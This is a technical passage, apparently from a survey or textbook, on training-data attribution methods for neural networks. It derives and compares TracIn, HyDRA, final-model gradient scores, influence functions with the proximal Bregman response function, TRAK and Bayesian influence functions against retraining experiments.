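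$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(z_i,q) = \ell(q;\theta_0) - \ell(q;\theta_T).$$

If the query loss falls from 2.3 to 0.3 during training, the scores add up to exactly 2.0.

Leave-one-out effects have no such property, and Pruthi and colleagues consider them the worse measure when a dataset contains duplicates. If a model learned a fact from two copies of a document, each copy may have a leave-one-out effect near zero, because the other remains when it is removed. The idealised score instead divides the credit between them. This argument is reasonable for someone who wants to know where the model's knowledge came from, but someone deciding whether to delete one of the copies needs the leave-one-out effect.

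To compute the idealised score, one has to evaluate the query before and after every step that used the example. TracIn instead adds up the first-order estimate of each drop, $\eta_t\, \nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^\top \nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$. This discards the curvature of the query loss along the step. (For Adam, the optimiser's actual update should replace the raw gradient.)

With a batch of $B$ examples, the first-order change is a sum with one term per example, so each example receives its own dot product times $\eta_t/B$. The exact change doesn't divide so neatly. Its second-order part is

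$$-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\eta_t}{B}\right)^2 \sum_{i,j \in B_t} \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)^\top H_q\, \nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t),$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query loss. Most of these terms belong to pairs of examples. Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide them and so defined the idealised score only for single-example steps, though a later method, In-Run Data Shapley, does divide them.

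Pruthi and colleagues checked the tangent approximation on an MNIST classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each step with the actual change, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. The approximation therefore predicted the effect of a whole batch well in that network. They did not test how TracIn divides the change among the examples in a batch, or whether the change lasted.

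### How curvature reduces the improvement

The size of the discarded term is easy to work out when the query is the training example itself. Let its loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta - a)^2$, with curvature $h > 0$ and gradient $g = h(\theta - a)$. One step on this example multiplies $\theta - a$ by $1 - \eta h$, so the loss falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-a)^2\left[1 - (1-\eta h)^2\right] = \eta g^2\left(1 - \frac{\eta h}{2}\right).$$

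TracIn keeps $\eta g^2$ and drops a term that is $\eta h/2$ times as large. At $\eta h = 0.1$, the actual improvement is 95% of the predicted one. At $\eta h = 1$, the step lands on the minimum and the improvement is half the prediction. At $\eta h = 2$, the parameter lands equally far away on the other side of the minimum, so the loss does not change. Above $\eta h = 2$, the loss rises, but the score is still positive because $\eta g^2$ cannot be negative.

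In a network, $h$ is the curvature of the example's loss along its own gradient. Averaging over a batch of 64 divides the example's contribution to the step by 64, but the step also includes the other 63 gradients, so it can still be long enough for curvature to matter.

### What remains at the end of training

Suppose the run uses $z$ once, at step $s$. TracIn's score is

$$\nabla\ell(q;\theta_s)^\top\, \frac{\eta_s}{B}\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

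TracIn evaluates the query gradient at the step where the training example is used, while the unrolled formula evaluates it at the end of training. TracIn also omits the factors $\mathbf{I} - \eta_t H_t$ for the steps in between, so later training cannot change the credit an example has already received.

Making TracIn more precise would therefore not turn it into the unrolled formula. In the three-step run of the previous section, the first example's score is 0.30, close to the actual drop of 0.295 at its step, but skipping the example changes the final loss by only 0.201. Further steps would shrink the displacement in a valley or enlarge it on a ridge, but the score would stay at 0.30 either way.

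Gradient dot products can even get the sign of an example's influence wrong. Suppose an example raises a parameter towards the best value for the query, and later training carries the parameter past that value. The example lowered the query loss when the run used it, but the parameter would have ended up closer to the best value without it. The drop in loss is guaranteed to equal the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect only at the last step of a run.

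### Checkpoints in place of steps

Even with the later factors gone, TracIn still needs the parameters at every step that used the example. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved models instead:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\, \nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_j})^\top \nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_j}).$$

Pruthi and colleagues assume that the run uses each example exactly once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant there. They then evaluate both gradients at the first checkpoint after the example's use. This discards the example's exact position in the run, so a document used just after one checkpoint is scored with the same parameters as one used just before the next. They see some advantage in this, because another run would shuffle the data differently. The formula can also score an example that was never in the training set, by estimating the effect of using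 it at each checkpoint.

The choice of checkpoints affects the ranking. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels and counted the mislabelled examples near the top of the ranking. More mislabelled deer and frogs ranked near the top with the 30th checkpoint, and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. They recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. At very early checkpoints the loss still fluctuates, and checkpoints after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training correlated better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did.

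### HyDRA

One can also drop the Hessian while still estimating the effect on the final model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, start from the unrolled derivative for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. They remove the Hessian of the data loss and keep that of the penalty. For plain SGD, the displacement caused by leaving out $z$ then follows

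$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\delta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),$$

with the last term present only at steps that use $z$. Their version for SGD with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, tracks the change in momentum too.

In practice $\lambda$ is so small that the displacement hardly shrinks. With the settings Chen and colleagues used for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, weight decay would remove at most about 3% of a displacement over 20 epochs. HyDRA's score is therefore almost a dot product between the query gradient and the sum of the example's gradients from the steps that used it, each multiplied by that step's learning rate. Unlike TracIn, HyDRA takes the query gradient at the end of the run. In the three-step example this gives 0.244, which is closer to the true 0.201 but still too large, because the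 formula leaves out the pull of the later examples.

Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the derivative of the parameters with respect to the example's weight:

$$\text{error} < L M \frac{\eta_1}{\eta_t \lambda}.$$

Here $L$ bounds the magnitude of the training loss's curvature, whether positive or negative, and $M$ bounds the size of the true derivative. The proof assumes that training converges and that such an $M$ exists, but it does not need a convex loss. The bound is very loose. Estimating zero for every example would give an error of at most $M$, but with a constant learning rate, $L = 1$ and the weight decay of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ used for Fashion-MNIST, the bound allows an error of $50{,}000\,M$. A falling learning rate raises the bound further.

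The proof of their second theorem, which states that the error vanishes if the learning rate decays exponentially, is faulty. It assumes that $(1-\eta_t\lambda)^t$ approaches zero, but under exponential decay it approaches 1. The later steps are too small, even combined, to erase an early error.

HyDRA did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. Chen and colleagues compared it with the full unrolled derivative for 500 Fashion-MNIST images, in a network with 61,706 parameters trained for 200 epochs. HyDRA's Spearman correlation with the unrolled derivative settled at 0.986, and it gave the wrong sign for 1.4% of images. Influence functions reached a correlation of 0.820 and gave the wrong sign for 13.0%. Dropping the Hessian evidently did little harm to the ranking in this network, possibly because the learning rate fell during training and brought the later factors close to 1.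 However, Chen and colleagues did not retrain without the images to check the unrolled derivative itself, so the comparison leaves out any errors it shares with HyDRA.

Tracking 20,000 images through one epoch of a network with 176,122 parameters took about 49 hours with Hessian-vector products and about three minutes without them. HyDRA still needs as much storage as forward accumulation, which is 14 gigabytes in this case. For a model with a billion parameters, each example would need four gigabytes.

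### Only the final model

People who download an open model often have neither its earlier checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. They can still compute $\nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_T)$, which is TracIn with only the final checkpoint. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this dot product estimates how leaving $z$ out of a little further training would affect the query loss. If the final model is trained for one small gradient step, once on the full dataset and once without $z$, the resulting parameters differ by a multiple of $\nabla\ell(z;\theta_T)$, and the query losses differ by the same multiple of the dot product.

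Wei and colleagues therefore describe the score as the final model's sensitivity to an example, not the example's contribution to the model. The two can differ greatly for an example the model has learned well. Such an example may have strongly influenced the model early in training, but once the model predicts its label with near certainty, its gradient is close to zero, and so is its score for every query.

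Examples that the model still gets wrong have the opposite problem. Their gradients are long, which can place them near the top or bottom of the ranking for many unrelated queries. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified examples from their lists of influential texts for this reason. A common alternative is to replace the dot product with the cosine similarity, which divides it by the lengths of both gradients. Only the division by the training gradient's length can change the ranking for a given query. For example, if the query gradient has length 1, a training gradient of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 gives a dot product of 1.0, and one of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.45. The second example resembles the query more, but a step on the first would lower the query loss by more than twice as much. Normalisation therefore helps to find examples related to the query, but it removes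 information needed to estimate the size of their effect.

Gradient length also accounts for much of the early evidence for TracIn. Pruthi and colleagues changed a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training labels to plausible wrong ones and ranked the images by "self-influence", each image's influence score on its own loss. TracInCP placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and a method called representer points placed fewer than half there. Because the dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, this test shows that mislabelled images have long gradients. It doesn't compare the gradients of different examples.

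### Which layers to include

The dot product over a whole network is the sum of the dot products over its layers, and many implementations keep only the last layer. Doing so is cheap. The gradient of a fully connected layer's weights is an outer product of two vectors, the layer's input $x$ and the gradient $v$ of the loss with respect to its output. For two examples, the dot product of the weight gradients is therefore

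$$(v^\top v')(x^\top x').$$

With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this takes about two thousand multiplications instead of a million.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a poor choice for text classifiers. Different examples have similar gradients there, so they push the same weights back and forth, and each receives a large score for a push that others cancel. To measure this cancellation, they divide the total length of all the examples' gradient steps by the distance that the weights actually moved. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores for a query, retrained, and measured the change in the model's output for the correct class. A good estimator should lower that output when it selects helpful examples for removal and raise it when it selects harmful ones. For a small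 convolutional network that sorts news articles into four classes, they found:

| Weights used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

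The scores in the table already leave out the bias terms, which are constants that the network adds to a layer's outputs. Including them made the selections worse, even though they made up only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the first layer. Their cancellation ratio was 16,789.

TracIn did about as well with the first layer alone as with the whole network, even though leaving out layers should make it a worse estimate of the drop in loss. This makes sense if many of the drops do not last. If one example raises a bias and the next lowers it again, both can receive large scores even though their changes cancel out before training ends. The unrolled formula would account for at least some of this cancellation through its factors for later steps.

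The first layer of a language model holds the word embeddings, one vector per word. A text's gradient is zero for words it does not contain, so the first-layer score depends only on words that the training text and the query share, including the start and end markers that many models add to every input. The gradients for these words still reflect context because they pass back through all the higher layers. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise toxic comments, and removed between 10 and 100 training comments for each of 40 queries. Removing comments scored as helpful changed the output by an average of −0.100 when they used first-layer scores and −0.013 when they used last-layer scores. They retrained ten times for each removal, which makes this stronger evidence than a search for wrong labels.

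Yeh and colleagues caution that their analysis of the last layer may not apply to models that generate text or to fine-tuning only the last layer. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes their preference for the first layer in language models.

### Comparison with further training

Wei and colleagues tested final-model scores against the results of actual further training. They used small two-layer networks on four tabular datasets, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and BERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they chose 50 or 100 training examples and continued training without each one in turn, at a tenth of the original learning rate. They repeated this with 100 random data orders and averaged the results. BERT alone required 5,000 further training runs of about 12 minutes each, or 1,000 GPU-hours.

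They used cosine similarity to compare the true and estimated effects after different amounts of further training. The dot product started among the best of the eight methods they compared and then declined, as expected of a single-step estimate. Influence functions computed with standard iterative solvers held up better as training continued, but never reached the dot product's best values. The unnormalised dot product generally did better than its cosine version, consistent with the derivation.

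All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular datasets. For each SST-2 query, all but one or two of the true effects were close to zero. Averaging over data orders brought the measured effects closer to the estimates on every dataset, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. The scores therefore predict the average over possible continuations better than the outcome of any single one.

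For two of the tabular datasets (concrete strength and building energy efficiency), Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch, leaving out each chosen example in turn. The gradient-based scores, including influence functions, were nearly uncorrelated with these leave-one-out effects. That matches the derivation, which covers small changes to the final model, not retraining from the start. A single-checkpoint dot product also scored near zero in a 2026 test against retraining.

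The same experiments give another reason not to judge an estimator's accuracy by how well it detects wrong labels. Wei and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels among the chosen examples in three datasets, then ranked those examples by their measured effects after one epoch of further training. The ranking separated wrong labels from right ones with a score of 0.995 on SST-2 but only 0.627 on Folktables, a set of US census records (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even an estimator that predicted these effects perfectly would therefore have been a mediocre detector of wrong labels on Folktables.

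### When a dot product is enough

Gradient dot products are easy to compute. TracInCP with $k$ checkpoints needs $k$ gradients per training example, which takes about as much computation as $k$ extra epochs. It needs no Hessian, matrix inverse or damping constant. One can compress the gradients by random projection, store them, and use nearest-neighbour search to find the highest-scoring examples for each new query. Pruthi and colleagues did this for the last layer of an image classifier trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, using three checkpoints and compressing each gradient to 1,472 numbers. At four bytes per number, the compressed gradients take up about 7.5 gigabytes per checkpoint.

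The scores can also be useful without being accurate estimates of influence. Chen and colleagues gave 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, discarded the 80% with the lowest HyDRA scores, and retrained. Test accuracy rose from 31% to 72%, compared with 42% when influence functions chose the images to discard. The gain depended on the amount of label noise. With half the labels wrong on Fashion-MNIST, the same procedure changed accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.3%.

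Dot products are best suited to decisions about the next few steps of training. For example, Wang and colleagues improved the training of Pythia-410M by choosing batches whose gradients were similar to those of validation data. The dot product is useful here because it estimates how much a step on a batch would lower the validation loss from the current parameters.

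## What do influence functions measure when the loss is not convex?

An influence function accounts for curvature, which a gradient dot product leaves out, by putting the inverse of the Hessian between the two gradients. It needs only the final model, not a record of the training run. Statisticians developed it for models whose loss has a single minimum. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks, which usually violate that condition. One can still compute the formula for a network, but it is much less clear what the result estimates.

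### The inverse-Hessian formula

Suppose training ends at a minimum $\theta^*$ of the average loss $L$, so that $\nabla L(\theta^*) = 0$. To lower the weight of example $z$, subtract $\varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$ from $L$. At $\varepsilon = 1/n$ the example is gone. Let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the minimum of the changed loss. The gradient is zero there too:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

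Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla\ell(z;\theta^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*).$$

Multiplying by $1/n$ gives the first-order displacement of the parameters, and multiplying that by the query gradient gives the influence:

$$I(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*).$$

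Koh and Liang measure the effect of raising an example's weight, so their formula has a minus sign. For the mean of 1, 2 and 6 in the first section, the Hessian is 1, the query gradient is 2 and the gradient for the example 6 is $-3$. Without that sign, the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 \times (-3) = -2$, which matches the result of direct differentiation.

The derivation assumes convergence at the start, because the gradient is zero only if training has reached a minimum. It assumes invertibility when it moves $H$ to the other side of the equation. If the loss is flat in one direction, $H$ has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. It assumes uniqueness when we take $\theta(1/n)$ to be the model that retraining would produce, because the derivation follows the minimum next to $\theta^*$ and retraining from scratch could end at another one.

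Training a strongly convex loss to convergence meets all these conditions. The two-parameter network of the first section does not meet them all, even at a perfect minimum, because its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue there and the minimum is not unique.

The inverse Hessian divides each component of a gradient by the curvature in that direction. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training examples: moving the parameters along a steep direction would raise their losses, while moving them along a nearly flat one would barely raise them. In their logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian makes every training 7 appear to help with a test 7 and every 1 appear to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images have a negative dot product. When they include it, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful.

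To avoid forming and inverting $H$, one solves $Hs = \nabla\ell(q;\theta^*)$ for the vector $s$ using Hessian-vector products, and then takes the dot product of $s$ with each training gradient. Conjugate gradients is a standard way to solve such a system. LiSSA, which also appeared in the mislabelling tests of the first section, repeats the update

$$s \leftarrow \nabla\ell(q;\theta^*) + (\mathbf{I} - H)\,s$$

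with $H$ estimated from a few randomly chosen examples each time. If the loss is scaled so that every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2, this settles at the solution. A negative eigenvalue of $-0.1$ would make the error grow by 10% per repetition. The repeated factor $\mathbf{I} - H$ resembles those of the unrolled formula, and the influence function is in fact the limit of unrolling a long run near a minimum.

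### Damping and the first retraining test

To deal with negative and zero eigenvalues, Koh and Liang add a positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian $H$ and use $(H + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}$. This amounts to replacing the loss around the final parameters with a quadratic bowl. If $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, the bowl curves upwards in every direction and the inverse exists.

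The choice of $\lambda$ matters most where the curvature is weakest. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a direction with curvature 4 has a factor of 0.249 instead of 0.25, which hardly changes the score. A flat direction has a factor of 100, and halving $\lambda$ would double it. A direction with curvature $-0.005$ has a factor of 200. Training would push two runs apart along that direction, but the damped formula treats it as if the loss curved slightly upward.

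Koh and Liang tested the damped formula on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of MNIST. Training had not converged, since a further 500,000 steps lowered the loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They picked a misclassified test image and found the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. For each of these, they removed only that image and continued training from the final parameters for 30,000 steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

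This was encouraging, given that the network violated the derivation's assumptions, and they report that the pattern held for other test images. But every retraining run started from the finished model, so the test could not show whether an example affected which minimum the network reached. The test also used only the examples with the largest scores, where a high correlation is easier to get than among typical examples, whose effects are small and similar.

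### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked how far that result extends. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained the network by full-batch gradient descent for 60,000 steps. To measure the effect of removing an example, they retrained from the final parameters for 7,500 steps without it. They used the test flower with the highest loss as the query and compared rankings over the most influential sixth of the training set.

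For a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.508, and the Hessian was singular, so computing the estimates required damping of 0.001. In a separate test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also made the estimates worse, and the estimated sizes of the parameter changes became particularly unreliable beyond five layers, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose steadily.

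Approximating the inverse Hessian with LiSSA made the Iris results only slightly worse, so the solver could not explain the failures. Basu and colleagues attribute them to the first-order approximation. Curvature can change quickly around the final parameters of a deep network, and removing an example then moves the parameters further than the quadratic approximation predicts. They also found that accuracy varied a lot between test points, and that on ImageNet even the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

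The accuracy of influence functions depends so much on weight decay and the choice of query that "fragile" is a fair description, but the retraining can also cause a low correlation. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) re-examined the apparent failures and concluded that the training procedure behind them is not valid for most applications of deep learning. If the retrained model has changed for reasons unrelated to the missing example, even an accurate estimate of the example's effect will correlate poorly with the measured change.

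### Three gaps between retraining and the damped formula

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations by building a chain of models from retraining to the influence estimate. Each model differs from the one before it in a single respect, so the distance between their outputs measures the effect of that change.

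The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and retraining from the finished model. If the loss is strongly convex, both runs end at the same minimum. In a network with many minima, gradient descent tends to stay near its starting point, so the two runs can end far apart. The influence formula is derived from small movements around $\theta^*$, so it corresponds to retraining from the finished model (the warm start).

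Damping creates the proximity gap. Adding $\lambda\mathbf{I}$ to the Hessian is the same as adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ to the loss before differentiating. The damped formula therefore describes retraining with a penalty for moving away from the finished model's parameters $\theta^*$, which ordinary retraining does not have.

The non-convergence gap arises because people usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. If training resumes without one example, the parameters move mostly because the network is still learning from all the others. Bae and colleagues regard this learning as a nuisance, since it would occur whichever example one removed. They remove its effect by replacing the training loss with one that the trained model already minimises.

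### The proximal Bregman response function

Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not it converged, and let $f(\theta,x_i)$ be the network's output for training input $x_i$. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2,$$

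with $\varepsilon = 1/n$ for removal.

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training set. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the amount by which the loss at a new output $u$ exceeds its tangent at the old output $v$:

$$D_i(u,v) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(v) - \nabla\ell_i(v)^\top(u-v).$$

For the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(u-y)^2$, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u-v)^2$. The old prediction $v$ replaces the label $y$ as the target, so fitting the true labels better does not in itself reduce the divergence. For cross-entropy, the divergence also compares the new class probabilities with the old ones.

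The middle term is the negative of the loss on $z$, so minimising it raises that loss, which stands in for removing $z$. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near their old values. Together, the three terms describe how the model would change if its loss on $z$ rose but its predictions and parameters otherwise stayed as close as possible to what they were.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the two remaining terms are never negative and both are zero at $\theta^s$. The finished model is therefore an exact minimum of this objective even if it is nowhere near a minimum of the training loss, and the derivation from the start of this section applies again. It gives

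$$I(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta^s)^\top (G + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s), \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i.$$

Here $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs for example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of its loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the part of the Hessian that is multiplied by the slope of the loss. That part is zero here because the Bregman divergence has zero slope at the old outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive $\lambda$ makes $G + \lambda\mathbf{I}$ invertible. Many researchers had used $G$ as a convenient substitute for the Hessian, but for the PBRF it is exact.

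A computed score still differs from the PBRF because of two sources of error. Linearisation error comes from replacing the response to removal with its tangent at $\varepsilon = 0$. Solver error comes from solving the linear system only approximately, for example by stopping LiSSA early.

The three-step run from the second section shows how much these targets can differ. Training on 1, 2 and 3 stopped at $\theta = 0.561$, and the query is another example at 3. For each definition, the table gives the change in query loss from removing the 1, with no damping.

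| Counterfactual or estimate | Change in query loss |
|---|---|
| The same three-step run, skipping the 1 | +0.201 |
| Further training on 2 and 3 until convergence | −2.849 |
| PBRF | +0.559 |
| Influence function | +0.357 |

Further training with all three examples would change the loss by −2.474, which accounts for most of the −2.849. The remaining −0.375 is the effect of removing the 1 from the converged model, and it has the opposite sign to the influence function computed at $\theta = 0.561$. The PBRF avoids the extra training by holding predictions at their current values. It still differs from the influence function because removing one of three examples is too large a change for the linearisation to be accurate.

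### The measured sizes of the gaps

Bae and colleagues trained models of several kinds and removed 20 random training examples from each, one at a time. They measured each gap as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training set. A selection of their results:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
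| Network with two hidden layers, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Output scales differ between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The gaps also do not add up to the total distance, because a later change can undo an earlier one. Even so, changes in the question account for nearly all the movement within each row, while linearisation and solving account for little, except in the transformer.

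The zeros for linearisation are less impressive than they look, because removing one example among thousands barely moves the PBRF from $\theta^s$, which keeps the tangent's absolute error small. The tangent could still rank the examples badly, which correlations test directly. In five networks trained on MNIST, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. The correlation between influence estimates and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 examples.

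Bae and colleagues also varied the training settings of a network with two hidden layers on MNIST. More weight decay shrank every gap, consistent with Basu and colleagues' findings, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping made the linear system easier to solve and the tangent more accurate, but it widened the proximity gap. The two groups disagree about depth. Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between depth and any gap in networks of 1 to 15 layers. They also found that linearisation error fell as the network became wider. Wide networks behave more like linear models, so the lower correlation that Basu and colleagues measured in wider networks may have had a cause other than linearisation error.

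### Does the new target rescue the method?

Influence functions estimate the PBRF well, which makes it a useful target for testing solvers and curvature approximations. Using this target does not make them better at predicting leave-one-out effects. Nobody trains a network by minimising the PBRF objective, and the analyst chooses its value of $\lambda$. Bae and colleagues accept that the PBRF differs from leave-one-out retraining, but argue that the usual uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need exact retraining. In their test, inspecting the 20% of training examples with the highest self-influence under the PBRF uncovered over 80% of the wrong labels. As the previous section explained, success on this task is only weak evidence that a method can predict the effects of removing examples.

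A less prominent experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that influence functions say something about real training. Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once on all the data and once without an example, and added the difference between the two results to the finished model's parameters. This cancels the shared effect of training for longer but keeps the original loss and has no proximity penalty. The table shows Spearman correlations with influence functions that use the damped Hessian:

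| Dataset | From scratch | Warm start | Difference of two continuations | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Energy efficiency | −0.24 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

Subtracting the effect of longer training raised the correlation on every dataset, so Bae and colleagues are right that some of the apparent failure came from the comparison. The estimates moderately predict how an example would affect *further* training, which is consistent with what Wei and colleagues found when they tested final-model scores. However, Schioppa and colleagues (2023) found that such predictions become less accurate as that training continues.

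The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss. An example can affect which features a network learns early on or which minimum it approaches, and these effects are part of its influence in the ordinary sense. A formula that starts from the finished model cannot recover them. They may not matter for adjusting a deployed model so that it no longer fits one document, but they are needed to work out what the model would have become without that document.

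### TRAK

Park and colleagues avoid non-convexity in TRAK by replacing the network with a linear model before computing influence. Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label, and let $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log-odds. The loss $-\log p$ equals $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, which is convex in $g$. A network's $g$ is a complicated function of its parameters, but its tangent at the trained parameters is linear:

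$$g(x;\theta) \approx g(x;\theta^s) + \nabla g(x;\theta^s)^\top(\theta - \theta^s).$$

With this substitution, training becomes logistic regression, where the gradient $\nabla g$ plays the part of the input. The loss is then convex, and a Newton step from its minimum estimates the effect of removing an example. Let $\phi_i$ be the gradient for example $i$ after a random projection to a few thousand numbers. TRAK's score from one model is

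$$\phi_q^\top\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

A positive score means the example raises the log-odds of the query's correct label. The factor $1 - p_i$ gives little weight to examples that the model predicts with confidence. In exact logistic regression, each term in the sum would also have a weight of $p_j(1-p_j)$, which TRAK omits.

The projection saves memory, and it usually makes the matrix invertible if it leaves fewer dimensions than there are training examples. Without it, a network with more parameters than examples has directions orthogonal to every $\phi_j$, so the matrix has no inverse. TRAK then averages its scores over several independently trained models to estimate the average effect over training runs. According to Barez and colleagues, its scores are about as good as those of datamodels and take much less computation.

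TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation, which makes the fitting problem convex, but training the network itself is still non-convex. The approximation uses gradients from a network that has already learned from every example, including the one to be removed. TRAK can therefore estimate how the linear model's coefficients would change without that example, but not how the network's learned features would have differed. Averaging over models makes the estimate depend less on any one minimum, but it doesn't remove this limitation.

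### Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian influence functions, introduced in 2025, dispense with the Hessian by considering many parameter settings near the trained model instead of one. Give each setting a probability that falls as its training loss or its distance from $\theta^s$ rises:

$$P_w(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\Big).$$

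The behaviour to explain is now the average query loss under this distribution. Differentiating that average with respect to $w_i$ gives minus the covariance between the two losses. Lowering the weight reverses the sign, so

$$I(z_i,q) \approx \operatorname{Cov}_{\theta \sim P_{\mathbf{1}}}\big(\ell(z_i;\theta),\,\ell(q;\theta)\big).$$

If parameter settings with high loss on the training example also tend to have high loss on the query, the covariance between the two losses is positive and the example helps. Near a strongly convex minimum with plenty of data, the distribution over parameters is approximately Gaussian with covariance $(nH)^{-1}$. Replacing both losses with their linear approximations then recovers the classical formula. The covariance between the losses can be computed without inverting a matrix, so it still exists where the Hessian $H$ is singular or has negative eigenvalues.

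In practice, one draws samples by taking noisy gradient steps around the trained parameters and recording the loss on every training example and query. This avoids the error from solving a linear system but introduces sampling error. With 100 independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses is typically off by about 0.1, which could hide many real effects of single examples. The error is larger with noisy gradient steps because the draws resemble one another.

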